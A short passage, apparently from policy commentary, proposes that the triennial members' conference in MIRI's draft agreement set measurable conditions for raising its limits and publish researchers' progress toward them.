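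MIRI's draft already provides for a conference of all members every three years. The first conference could set measurable conditions for raising the limits, and later ones could publish researchers' progress toward meeting them. The limits would stay in force in the meantime, but a government that wanted to keep them after the conditions were met would have to defend that position in public.
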